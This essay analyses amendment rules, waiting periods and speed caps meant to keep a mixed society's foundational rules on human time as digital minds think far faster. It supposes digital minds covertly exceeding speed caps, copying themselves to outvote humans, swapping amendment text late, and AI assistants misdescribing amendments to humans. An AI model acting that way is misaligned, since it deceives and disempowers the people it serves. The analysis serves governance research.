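# Speed caps, waiting periods and amendment rules on human time for societies of digital minds

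## Subjective speed, calendar time and three kinds of rule

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an artificial intelligence or an emulation of a human brain. Such a mind could in principle think many times faster than a person. No society with large numbers of digital minds exists yet, but one might debate, agree on and rewrite its basic laws within days, before most of its human members had learned of the debate. The concern is mainly with foundational rules, such as constitutional rights, which take precedence over ordinary rules and are harder to change. For humans in a mixed society, these would include whatever protects their property and their lives. Speed caps, waiting periods and limits on the number of amendments are ways to keep change in such rules slow enough for humans to take part in it.

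### Why a digital mind could run fast

Some researchers use "digital mind" more narrowly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will have been created by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously. The wider definition is more useful for questions about amending rules, because a system that feels nothing could still draft an amendment and negotiate support for it. Whether digital minds have experiences matters more to the question of how a slow rule would harm them.

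The experts in that survey thought the first digital minds were more likely to be AI systems built by machine learning than brain simulations. Nobody has yet run an emulation of a person at any speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produce them, at a chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but they cannot yet record single electrical spikes from every neuron in any animal's brain. The simulations that approach human scale use much simplified neurons.

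The case for high speeds comes from hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that signals can travel faster through electronics than along nerves. They conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times, given enough hardware. Clock speed is only a loose guide to speed of thought, because a chip may need a great many cycles to reproduce one event in a brain. The comparison therefore shows that there is room for large speed-ups, but not how large they would be in practice. Each speed-up also requires extra hardware.

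In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Robin Hanson described a society of emulations, or "ems", that run at a wide range of speeds but typically at 1,000 times human speed. Their whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a great deal of history could still happen in that time. If the economy doubled every month and an em fitted a century-long career into each doubling, ten months would hold at least ten subjective centuries of cultural and social change.

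### Converting calendar time

Subjective time is time as measured by the thinking or experience a mind gets through. The speed ratio is the number of subjective years a digital mind lives through in one calendar year, and a human's ratio is 1. The conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = calendar time × speed ratio

The formula rests on the principle that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose this in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where all their claims are tentative. The table applies the formula to waits of 14 and 90 days, which are close to what people have suggested for present AI systems.

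| Speed ratio | Calendar time for one subjective year | A 14-day wait | A 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a human) | 1 year | 14 days | 90 days |
| 10 | about 37 days | about 4.6 months | about 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | about 8.8 hours | about 38 years | about 246 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 38,000 years | about 246,000 years |

At a ratio of 10, a 90-day wait lasts about two and a half subjective years, which is comparable to slow human legislation. At 1,000, it lasts about 246 subjective years, longer than the United States Constitution has been in force. Hanson expects a long-lived em to have a useful career of perhaps one subjective century before it retires to a slower speed. An amendment approved at the start of the wait would therefore take effect more than two careers later, after all the ems who voted for it had retired.

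### Why the speed of today's models is not a speed ratio

Current AI systems produce text very quickly, but their output rate may not show how their subjective speed compares with a human's. Language models write in tokens, word fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens, or roughly 560 words, per second. Ordinary service is slower. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a running comparison of models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67 tokens, or about 50 words, per second on its highest reasoning setting.

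Fifty words a second is about 20 times the speed of human speech, at about 150 words a minute, and about 13 times the speed of silent reading, at some 240. The ratio depends on the activity chosen, and neither activity measures thought. The figure also leaves out the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 348 seconds to begin answering and about seven more to write some 500 tokens. Timed from the question to the last word, it delivers about one word per second, which is slower than ordinary speech. Nobody knows how to convert those six minutes into an amount of human thinking.

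The fastest models also aren't the most intelligent. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the fastest model with a score on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, writes 428 tokens per second and scores 14. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 60, and writes 89 tokens per second.

A speed ratio is easier to justify when it compares two runs of the same model. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the fast version of GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard mode. If both runs perform the same computation and differ only in the time they take, the ratio is a valid measure of their relative speed. An emulation could be compared with its original brain in much the same way. An AI system with a different design has no human original, so its speed ratio with a human would have to rest on an agreed measure of thinking,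 which does not exist yet.

Generating text eight times faster does not make a digital mind eight times faster at its work, because some of that work involves waiting. An AI agent writes code, runs it, and waits for the result. If waiting takes up half the time, an eightfold gain in writing speed makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. Digital minds that had to deal with courts, factories or human voters would also spend part of their time waiting.

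### The upheaval argument

Bostrom and Shulman give the main reason to worry about high speed ratios. If wars, revolutions and expropriations kept coming at their historical intervals, but measured in digital minds' subjective time, a person with a normal lifespan would have to survive "an implausibly large number of upheavals". They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

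If a society of digital minds had one upheaval per subjective century, a human who lived 80 years would see eight upheavals at a speed ratio of 10. At a ratio of 1,000, the same human would see 800, or ten a year. To average one per human lifetime at that speed, upheavals would have to come 80,000 subjective years apart, and recorded human history covers only about 5,000 years.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point earlier, at Econlib (2016), while criticising Hanson's scenario. He argued that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation becomes a very high risk in each human generation. If the risk were 1% per em generation, and a human generation spanned 1,000 em generations, humans would have about one chance in 23,000 of getting through that human generation without a conflict. Caplan also expected the risk to grow, because ems would develop a separate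 identity within a few of their own generations. In his argument, speed compounds an existing risk of conflict but does not create it. He applied the argument only to minds with a humanlike psychology, and thought that robot-like AIs would leave humans in charge.

Writers on the subject disagree about whether political change would scale with subjective time. Amendment procedures could also address only some of the events that Bostrom and Shulman list. Expropriation can happen through a lawful change in the rules, but wars and revolutions usually bypass the rules, so a delay on amendments would do little to stop them.

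### The rules and what they hold still

Bostrom and Shulman name stability as a goal but do not specify which procedures would secure it. No single author has proposed speed caps, waiting periods and amendment limits together for digital minds. These ideas come from separate literatures, including constitutional law, blockchain governance, the regulation of electronic markets and philosophical work on digital minds.

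An amendment rate limit restricts the number of changes to foundational rules in a calendar period, say to one a year. A waiting period is a fixed calendar interval that must pass before a decision is final or takes effect. A speed cap is an upper limit on the speed ratio at which a mind may run.

Human-synchronized amendment is a variant of the waiting period in which an amendment cannot be completed until an event on the human calendar, such as an election or a human vote. This gives humans a say as well as time, but how much say depends on who can vote. Bostrom and Shulman note that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or modify one-person-one-vote democracy. If copies could vote in a general election, humans might have almost no influence over the result, even though the election took place on the human calendar.

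In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman favoured a rule of this general type for AI systems that take over military and police work. Any change to the rules governing those systems would need broad support, such as a supermajority. Shulman also suggested holding elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold, which would speed up the human political calendar instead of holding digital minds to it. This approach has limits. The interviewer imagined six-month terms of office, but for digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, six months would still be 500 subjective years.

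Separating four things that a group of minds can do makes each rule's effect clearer. They can think about a change, agree on it among themselves, enact it by altering the official text, and act, whether or not the text allows it.

| Rule | Thinking | Agreeing | Enacting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment rate limit | free | free | limited in number | free |
| Waiting period | free | free | delayed | free |
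| Human-synchronized amendment | free | free among digital minds | held until the human event | free |
| Speed cap | slowed | slowed | slowed only as far as thinking and agreeing are | slowed as far as it depends on thought |

The rules in the first three rows control the legal text and very little else. For example, digital minds running at a ratio of 1,000 and facing a 90-day wait could settle the terms of an amendment on the first afternoon and spend the remaining 246 subjective years arranging contracts, property and alliances as though it were already law. Existing law would still bind them during the wait if somebody enforced it. A speed cap does slow thought and discussion, but it does not limit the number of minds or, by itself, forbid any amendment or act.

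Rate limits and waiting periods are easy to confuse, but neither can replace the other. Under a limit of one amendment a year, the year's single amendment could still pass minutes after somebody proposed it, and it could replace the entire constitution. A 90-day wait does not limit the number of amendments. If minds filed one every hour, the first would take effect after 90 days and another would follow every hour. A society could prevent this by refusing new proposals until the previous one had failed or taken effect. The 90-day wait would then also limit it to about four amendments a year.

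The subjective length of a waiting period is its calendar length multiplied by the speed of the mind, so a speed cap shortens the wait for every mind that obeys it. A 90-day wait lasts 246 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, but would last only two and a half under a cap of 10. Humans would still have 90 days to read the proposal and object, while their opponents would have far less subjective time to prepare. A mind that secretly ran at 1,000 would keep its 246 years and gain an advantage over digital minds that obeyed the cap, as well as over humans.

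## Arguments for and against keeping foundational rules on human time

Most arguments for slow constitutions come from theorists who assumed that everyone in a society lives at the same speed. Some of those arguments still hold when one group lives a thousand times faster than another, but others are much weaker. The objections to slow constitutions change too.

### Slow rules beneath fast ones

People need to know what the law is before they can obey it or rely on it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that if AI agents came to write, interpret and enforce law at superhuman speed, they could "radically disrupt" the stability of legal rules, perhaps by making new ones so fast that humans could not know what the law was at any given time. The legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, whom Kolt cites, both treated stability as part of the rule of law.

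A delay would help with this problem but not with others that Kolt describes. AI agents might write judgments whose reasoning humans cannot follow, and an extra 90 days to read them would be of little use. The agents might also demand standards of care that no human could meet. Kolt recommends work on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems that comply with the law and respect its underlying values, and does not propose a delay.

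Kolt's warning applies to all law, so it does not explain why foundational rules should change more slowly than the rest. Sandberg offers one explanation in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of what happens to economies and governments as computing speeds up. He describes human institutions as layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions underneath and laws, policies, social norms and fashions above them. In his view, this layering lets people observe and control what is going on. For example, a voter can judge this year's policy against a constitution that was already in place last year.

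Sandberg also describes two kinds of gap that arise when computing outpaces people. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a system and its controller. Someone who reacts slowly while steering a boat turns too far one way and then too far the other, and a controller that falls far enough behind can lose control altogether. If the system and the controller speed up together, the control problem stays the same. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between computation and the human world, which makes it hard for people to set goals for the fast system. Keeping foundational rules on human time is a way to close both gaps for a small set of important decisions without slowing everything else.

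But Sandberg adds that if breaks emerge between the layers, there is no meaningful control. He suggests that this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments. A very slow constitution could cause a similar break. If digital minds ran at 1,000 times human speed and could amend their constitution once a calendar year, it would stay unchanged for 1,000 subjective years at a time while ordinary laws changed many times a day. It might become largely irrelevant to the society it was supposed to govern. Large organizations usually deal with this problem by handing urgent decisions to faster local units. If a province can prepare a revolt before the empire's army can reach it, the empire has to trust a local governor. In a society of humans and digital minds, these local decision-makers would probably be digital minds as well.

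Sandberg's other relevant idea is the "change budget", the amount of change that a person or organization can absorb without turning into something else. He argues that this depends on how much changes, not how long the change takes. However, he also thinks that people may accept a transformation if it happens gradually but not if it happens at once. The change budget supports limits on the size and number of amendments more than it supports a waiting period. An amendment that replaces the whole constitution would still replace all of it after a 90-day wait, although people could start adjusting once they had been warned.

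### Binding oneself in advance

Another familiar defence of slow amendment compares a society that adopts a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship came within earshot of the Sirens. The political theorist Jon Elster did the most to develop the comparison. A society that knows it will sometimes be angry or frightened can bind itself in advance. Delay is one way to do this, because the anger or fear that would carry an amendment today may fade before the amendment takes effect.

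If digital minds' passions cool at all, they presumably cool in subjective time. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a subjective week takes about ten minutes, and a wait of one calendar day would give an angry digital majority more than two and a half years to reconsider. The Ulysses argument therefore justifies a delay of about a day for minds at that speed, and the other 89 days of a 90-day wait need a different justification. Human voters need weeks or months to calm down, but that is a reason to delay human decisions.

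Elster came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly objected that citizens who disagree in good faith about rights are not like a man who knows he is about to go mad. If one side entrenches its view, it has only defeated the other. Both objections are stronger in a mixed society, because humans would probably write the first version of the rules, and most of the digital minds subject to them might not exist yet. A delay might still be justified as protection for the weaker party, but it would be hard to describe as a promise that digital minds had made to themselves.

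Unlike Ulysses, who was held by ropes and a crew who could not hear the song, a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its constitution. Levinson (2011) points out in *Parchment and Politics* that constitutions can succeed only if officials, popular majorities, interest groups and other political actors are committed to upholding them. So a waiting period would last only as long as those with the power to ignore it preferred to keep it.

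### Delay as a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would hold in society, so they could not favour themselves. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, looked for rules with a similar effect in the United States Constitution and found that some of them work by delay.

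If every law took effect only some years after enactment, legislators would have to decide without knowing who would gain, because they usually know what would benefit them next month but not what would benefit them in ten years. Vermeule stresses that the delay relies on existing uncertainty about long-term interests rather than creating it. His main example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election of Representatives. Legal scholars have suggested a similar delay for constitutional reform. According to an abstract on Election Law Blog, Akhil Amar raised the idea of postponing reforms for a long while so that the drafters would be less able to favour their own descendants, and Ned Foley worked out a way to do it.

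Whether this would work on digital minds depends on what they could predict. If they debated an amendment for one calendar week at a ratio of 1,000, they would have 19 subjective years to study its consequences. Extra thought cannot replace missing information, and Sandberg notes that fast computers often have to wait for news from the physical world. But a fast forecaster would have most of the information it needed, because the physical world changes little in 90 days. Most land, factories and bank accounts will still have the same owners, and nearly all of the same humans will be alive.

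The digital society itself would be much harder to forecast, because it would go through 246 subjective years in the same period and its members would think as fast as the forecaster. The veil would therefore hide which digital minds would gain from an amendment, but not whether digital minds as a group would gain at the expense of humans. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Mason urged the delegates to look after the lowest classes, because within a few years their own descendants would be among them. Digital minds would have no such reason to look after humans, because some humans might become emulations but emulations are unlikely to become human. A digital mind that voted to transfer human property to digital minds would know that it and its successors would be in the group that gained.

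A delay also creates less uncertainty for minds whose goals do not change, because they would know what they were going to want however long the delay. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI could preserve detailed goals for millions of years. Error correction would protect the stored information, and an institution could check for drift by restarting an original version of a mind and asking for its judgment.

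Impatience also changes the effect of a waiting period. If a digital mind discounted future benefits by 1% per subjective year, it would value a benefit 246 years away at about 9% of the same benefit today. A human with the same discount rate would reduce the value by only about a quarter of one percent over the same 90-day wait. The digital mind would have little reason to push a selfish amendment, as a veil intends, but it would also have little reason to resist an amendment that harmed whoever came later. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* describes a proposal by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal to use this effect deliberately. Legislators who would reject a difficult reform that takes effect today may agree to one that takes effect tomorrow. A waiting period could therefore make radical amendments easier to pass, especially if the voters expected to retire long before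 the amendments applied.

Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines how costs and benefits fall on different groups. They think timing rules can correct faults in deliberation and reduce agency problems, in which representatives serve themselves instead of the public. In a society of humans and digital minds, a calendar delay would burden digital minds far more. Suppose an amendment gave digital minds a right not to be deleted without a trial. With a 90-day wait, they would live 246 subjective years without that right, while humans would wait three months for a new right of their own.

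### The response-time condition

The more promising justification for a long delay is that humans need time to defend themselves. Sandberg writes that if the leaders of an organization need longer to "notice, understand and react" to a challenge than the challenge needs to develop, they will probably fail to deal with it. Citizens facing an amendment also have to organize, since few of them can stop it alone. This gives a condition that any protective delay must meet:

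delay > time to notice + time to understand + time to organize + time to act

Missile warnings show how much can depend on the time available to respond. Sandberg puts the flight time between Moscow and Washington at about 30 minutes, just enough for a telephone call between leaders. Between Islamabad and Delhi it is about five minutes. Leaders in South Asia could be as careful as those in Moscow and Washington and still not have time to find out whether a launch was an accident.

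Every term in the condition is measured in calendar time, so the speed ratio does not appear. Humans need the same number of days for a given proposal whether its authors think 10 times or 1,000 times faster than humans do. Speed matters indirectly, because it affects how many proposals there are, how long they are, and what their authors do while humans are reading.

Suppose digital minds pass an amendment that cancels human titles to land left unused for a year. It takes effect after 90 days unless humans reject it in a referendum, which they can call by collecting enough signatures. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

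| Stage | Humans working alone | Humans with AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the amendment | 7 days | 1 day |
| Understand its effects | 30 days | 10 days |
| Organize and collect signatures | 45 days | 40 days |
| Hold the referendum | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 112 days | 81 days |

Without help, the humans lose their land 22 days before they can finish voting, but with AI assistants they finish nine days early. Most of the time saved is in reading. The assistants save almost none on persuading neighbours to sign, which still happens at human speed. The assistants also have to be loyal, because one that sided with the amendment's drafters could describe it as a minor tidying of the land register, and the humans might not notice until they had lost their titles.

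Now suppose that digital minds pass 12 amendments on the same day, and the humans have only one team of experts, who study them one at a time. With assistants, the team understands the second amendment on day 21, and the referendum on it ends on day 91, one day too late. The referendum on the twelfth would end on day 191. A wait long enough for one amendment can therefore be too short for two, which is a good reason to combine a waiting period with a limit on the number of amendments. Digital minds could also write a million-word amendment very quickly, and one person reading at ordinary speed would need about 69 hours to read it once.

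The waiting period would also have to restart whenever the text changed. Otherwise digital drafters could publish a harmless version and replace it on the last afternoon. At a speed ratio of 1,000, they would have nearly six subjective weeks for the rewrite in a single hour. They would have a similar advantage during the campaign. If humans spent two weeks preparing a legal challenge, a digital team could spend as much subjective time on its answer in about 20 minutes.

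Humans could respond faster by preparing before any amendment appears. Sandberg, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on rapid transitions to advanced AI, mentions advance plans that people can carry out quickly. A permanent office with its own staff and the right to call a referendum would remove most of the 40 days spent on signatures, but it would also be an obvious target for bribery or persuasion.

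Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient. If humans had no referendum, veto or other power to block the amendment, a 90-day wait would only give them 90 days' notice of losing their land, though they might still sell it or bargain over it. Under human-synchronized amendment, an amendment fails unless humans approve it, so humans lose nothing by responding slowly, and digital minds have to get their attention. This protects humans better than a wait alone, but it also lets them block changes by doing nothing, including changes that digital minds badly need.

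### Pressure on other channels

The political theorist William Scheuerman gives the main reason to think that slow amendment could defeat its own purpose. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), he argues that technology and economic life have been accelerating for more than 150 years. Drafters can foresee less and less of the world a constitution will govern, so it goes out of date sooner and needs more frequent changes. But formal amendment is deliberately slow. In the United States, as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can defeat an amendment. The pressure for change therefore moves to institutions that can act sooner.

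Scheuerman argues that courts can reinterpret a constitution faster than anyone can amend it, but they tend to present major changes as ordinary interpretation, and voters have little control over them. Legislatures are more representative, but if they hurry, they lose the careful deliberation that justifies their authority. He expects executives to gain the most, because people already think of them as the branch that acts quickly, and because a president can use or even manufacture a crisis to justify haste. A slow amendment procedure can therefore protect the text while power moves to the least accountable branch. Scheuerman acknowledges that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration has helped executives gain power.

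Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the idea of a constitutional amendment to support the New Deal, saying, "We can no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags." For digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, twenty subjective years pass in about a week, so a 90-day wait would equal about 12 of Roosevelt's lags in a row. If one such lag was enough to turn a president away from formal amendment, digital minds would have a very strong motive to look for another route, and their courts and agencies could presumably work as fast as the minds themselves.

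Scheuerman answers that popular deliberation need not be slow. Eighteenth-century representatives spent weeks travelling, and letters could take months. Modern communications let huge numbers of people exchange views almost at once, while modern executives are large bureaucracies that often move slowly. This is a fair reply for a society of humans, but a much weaker one for a society of humans and digital minds. Faster communication does not make a person read or think a thousand times faster, so humans still cannot deliberate quickly enough to remove the pressure.

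Andrew Arato recommends different amendment rules for different parts of a constitution, so that political institutions would be easier to change while the Bill of Rights and the independence of judges kept stronger protection. Similarly, a mixed society could apply human-speed delays only to the rules that humans depend on, such as those on property, physical safety and the amendment procedure itself. Digital minds could change the rules for their own affairs at any speed. This would remove much of the pressure against the delays, but somebody would have to decide which rules affected humans. For example, a change to how digital minds elect their own officials might look internal but also determine who controls the power grid.

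Easy amendment also has problems. Scheuerman notes that American state constitutions, which are easier to amend than the federal one, filled up with detailed provisions, on matters such as railroads, that were soon out of date. He expects constitutions that legislatures can revise easily to become more complicated and less clear. If digital minds could amend everything at full speed, humans might be unable to follow the constitution, even if it was up to date.

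### Binding later generations

Slow amendment also allows past majorities to rule over people who never agreed with them. Posner and Vermeule's *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), in The Yale Law Journal, begins with the American principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". That principle restrains ordinary legislatures, but a constitution exists partly to bind future ones, which is why one generation's right to write a lasting constitution has always been controversial.

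In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. John Locke had gone to the other extreme more than a century earlier. Scheuerman notes that Locke wanted the constitution of Carolina to be unalterable forever and gave it no amendment procedure.

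Nineteen subjective years at a ratio of 1,000 last about seven calendar days. If digital minds followed Jefferson's rule by their own clocks, the constitution would expire about once a week, and humans would have to renegotiate their rights each time. On the human calendar, digital minds would live under the same law for 19,000 subjective years. A 90-day wait falls between these extremes but still covers about 13 of Jefferson's generations.

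Jefferson based his figure on human deaths, however, and digital minds might not die. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems need not age, and that stored copies could protect them from accidents. After 246 subjective years, such minds would be living under a rule they themselves had voted for. They might have changed their opinions completely, but they would not be governed by the dead. The objection is stronger for Hanson's ems, because those who had voted for the rule would all have retired by then.

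The creation of new minds may matter more than death. If the number of digital minds doubled every month, like the economy in Hanson's scenario, and none were lost, then ten months after a rule was adopted fewer than one in 1,000 of them would have existed when it was made. Nearly all of them could say that nobody had asked them. Human children and immigrants can say the same about the constitutions they live under, but they do not normally become the majority within a month. But if a rule lost its authority whenever most of the population was newer than the rule, anyone who could make enough copies could cancel it.

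The dead-hand objection is weaker here than it usually is against constitutions, because the humans who agreed to the rules are still alive. A rule adopted last year may be 1,000 subjective years old for digital minds, but for those humans it is recent, and they may have arranged their lives around it. That is a good reason to hear from them before anyone changes the rule, but not to give them a permanent veto.

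### Locking in a mistaken rule

Delaying amendments keeps bad rules in place as well as good ones. Finnveden and colleagues warn that institutions run by advanced AI could last for millions of years, which could be an existential catastrophe if their values were poorly chosen and inflexible. A 90-day wait falls far short of that kind of lock-in, but it could still keep a serious error in force for a very long subjective time. Suppose a society allows one amendment to take effect each January, and this year's contains a drafting error that prevents newly copied minds from owning property. The correction cannot take effect until next January, so at a ratio of 1,000 the copies cannot own property for 1,000 subjective years.

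Strict enforcement would make mistakes in slow-to-amend rules more harmful. Kolt worries that AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest breach of the law, which would leave no room for civil disobedience and might mean people are punished before they can challenge a rule in court. Human societies often live with outdated laws by not enforcing them. A society with slow amendment and perfect enforcement would have to apply a bad rule in every case until the rule was amended.

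Finnveden and colleagues also describe how temporary stability could become permanent. Like Bostrom and Shulman, they worry about frequent upheavals, and they think human leaders might have to make society much more stable just to get through their own lifetimes. That could require enforcing agreements centrally and continuously checking important AI systems. Once these measures were in place, making the society's institutions last many times longer might take little more effort. The people who set up the system would not need to intend permanent control, because they or their successors could extend it a little at a time.

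They respond to the fear of lock-in by arguing that some stability may be necessary to prevent it. Without protected rules, whichever group gained power first could entrench its own values. They suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A waiting period can fit this description because it delays such changes without blocking them, though a very high voting threshold might block them in practice.

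Sandberg adds a reason not to make every amendment wait. Staying in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it, and some amendments would repair dangerous faults. If a flaw in the constitution allowed one official to take control of every court, the official could easily do so during a 90-day wait. Most people would want an emergency procedure for such cases, but Scheuerman's account of executives who exploit crises suggests that ambitious leaders would declare emergencies whenever the wait was inconvenient.

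It may be safer to shorten the waiting period only when separate majorities of humans and digital minds agree. The waiting period exists mainly to protect humans, so they should be able to waive it when a change is urgent or clearly good for them. They could still be deceived, since digital minds could spend subjective years preparing a campaign that lasted a few days. Even an emergency vote would have to leave humans enough time to notice and understand the proposal.

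## Caps on running speed: hardware costs, parallel copies and the interests of digital minds

A speed cap would reduce how much more thinking digital minds can do than humans during a waiting period. But it would restrict the minds' own lives as well as their power to change the law, so it needs a stronger justification than a waiting period does.

### What a cap could limit

A government that wanted to slow digital minds could limit the frequency of their processors, the speed ratio of each mind, or the number of operations their computers perform.

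A processor's frequency is the number of clock cycles it completes per second, a few billion in current chips. Suppose a mind needs a billion sequential cycles for each subjective second. It runs at human speed on a chip that completes a billion cycles per second. If engineers rewrite its software to do more of the work in parallel, so that a subjective second takes only a million sequential cycles, the mind runs 1,000 times faster at the same frequency. A frequency cap would not prevent this speed-up, and it would slow down every other program on the chip.

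A compute cap is a limit on operations, either per second or in total. It affects speed only indirectly, because the number of operations also depends on how many minds there are and how much computing each of them needs:

operations per second = number of minds × speed ratio × operations per subjective second

Suppose each mind needs 10^15 operations for one subjective second. A data centre under a compute cap of 10^20 operations per second could run either 100,000 minds at human speed or one mind at 100,000 times human speed.

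Only a limit on the speed ratio directly restricts the gap between humans and digital minds. That ratio is also the hardest quantity to measure, because there is no agreed way to compare an AI system's thinking with a human's.

### The price of speed

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Neurons are slow compared with electronic circuits, and a brain gets its power from having billions of them working at once. At human speed, one circuit could therefore imitate many neurons in turn. An operator could double the mind's speed by buying twice as many circuits and assigning half as many neurons to each. Eventually each circuit would have too little work left to divide. Past that point, a 1% gain in speed would raise the cost by more than 1%, and further gains would be increasingly expensive until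 the mind could run no faster at any cost, perhaps at a billion times human speed.

Shulman and Bostrom adopt the same estimate for moderate speeds, that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware. The estimate rests on an untested argument from the design of brains, and it fits current language models less well. These models generate one token after another, and a chip serves users most cheaply when it handles many requests in a batch. Faster service usually means smaller batches and more traffic between chips, so each token costs more. For minds built this way, slow copies would be cheaper per token than fast ones even without a cap.

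Distance also limits speed. Light needs at least 37 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a digital mind in London would wait 37 subjective seconds for the first word of a reply, and at 1,000,000 it would wait more than ten subjective hours. Hanson therefore expects ems that talk to each other often to live close together and settle on a few common speeds, with those who often talk to humans running at near-human speed. A worldwide assembly of digital minds might choose to slow down for its debates, but a group in one building could debate at full speed and complete its plans before joining them.

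### The same thinking spread over more minds

If cost is proportional to speed, a thousand minds at a ratio of 1,000 need the same processing as a million minds at a ratio of 1. Each group lives through a million subjective years per calendar year. The slower group's main extra expense is storage, because it has a million minds to keep in memory instead of a thousand. This table uses invented costs of $1,000 a year for processing one mind at human speed and $100 a year for the memory that holds it.

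| | 1,000 minds at ratio 1,000 | 1,000,000 minds at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective years per calendar year, all minds together | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Subjective time for each mind in a 90-day wait | 246 years | 90 days |
| Processing cost per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Memory cost per year | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Votes, at one per mind | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With these figures, a cap at human speed makes thinking about 10% more expensive. If memory cost as much as processing, the cap would roughly double the price. Either way, it works like a tax on thinking that a rich group could pay. The added cost would be lower for copies that share most of their contents, because they could share memory. Language models already do this, with one set of trained weights in memory serving many conversations at once. Emulations that had lived separate lives could share less.

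A speed cap meant to protect humans could leave them worse off than no cap if it comes without limits on copying or on the votes of copies. Under one vote per mind, replacing fast minds with slow copies would give the digital side 1,000 times as many votes for the same amount of thinking (last row of the table).

Large numbers of copies are also central to some AI forecasts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems become able to fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today, which would make progress much faster. In that forecast, the number of copies could have much of the same effect as high speed in Hanson's scenario.

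### What copies cannot speed up

A speed cap slows work in which each step depends on the one before, however many copies share the work. A million minds can check a million clauses of a draft constitution in an afternoon, but extra minds do little to shorten a negotiation in which each side must read the other's last offer before replying.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave this limit its usual form in 1967. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers divide the rest equally, the job speeds up by a factor of

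1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

As the number of copies *n* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If 90% of a negotiation can happen in parallel, *s* is 10%, and even unlimited copies make it at most ten times faster.

Suppose the negotiation would take one team 100 days at human speed. The team would spend 10 of those days exchanging offers and replies, which must be done in sequence, and 90 studying drafts and consulting members, which can be divided among any number of teams.

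| Teams | At human speed | Under a cap of 10 | At ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| 10 | 19 days | 1.9 days | 27 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.1 days | about 1 day | about 15 minutes |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 1 day | about 14 minutes |

A speed cap cannot replace a waiting period. Capping digital minds at 10 times human speed lengthens their fastest possible negotiation from about 14 minutes to a day. That is a large change for them, but it would hardly help the humans in the earlier land titles example, who need 81 days to notice, understand and vote on the result. Even a cap at human speed would guarantee those humans only ten days.

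The sequential share of a real constitutional negotiation is unknown. Copies could make the work a hundred times faster if that share is 1%, but only twice as fast if it is 50%. Digital minds could also reduce the share. Instead of trading offers, each side might submit a complete list of the terms it would accept, and a program could find the overlap in one step. Copies of a single mind might not need to negotiate at all. But copies need briefing and coordination, which the formula ignores. Hanson gives this as a reason to use one very fast em for work that would otherwise need several ems to keep consulting each other.

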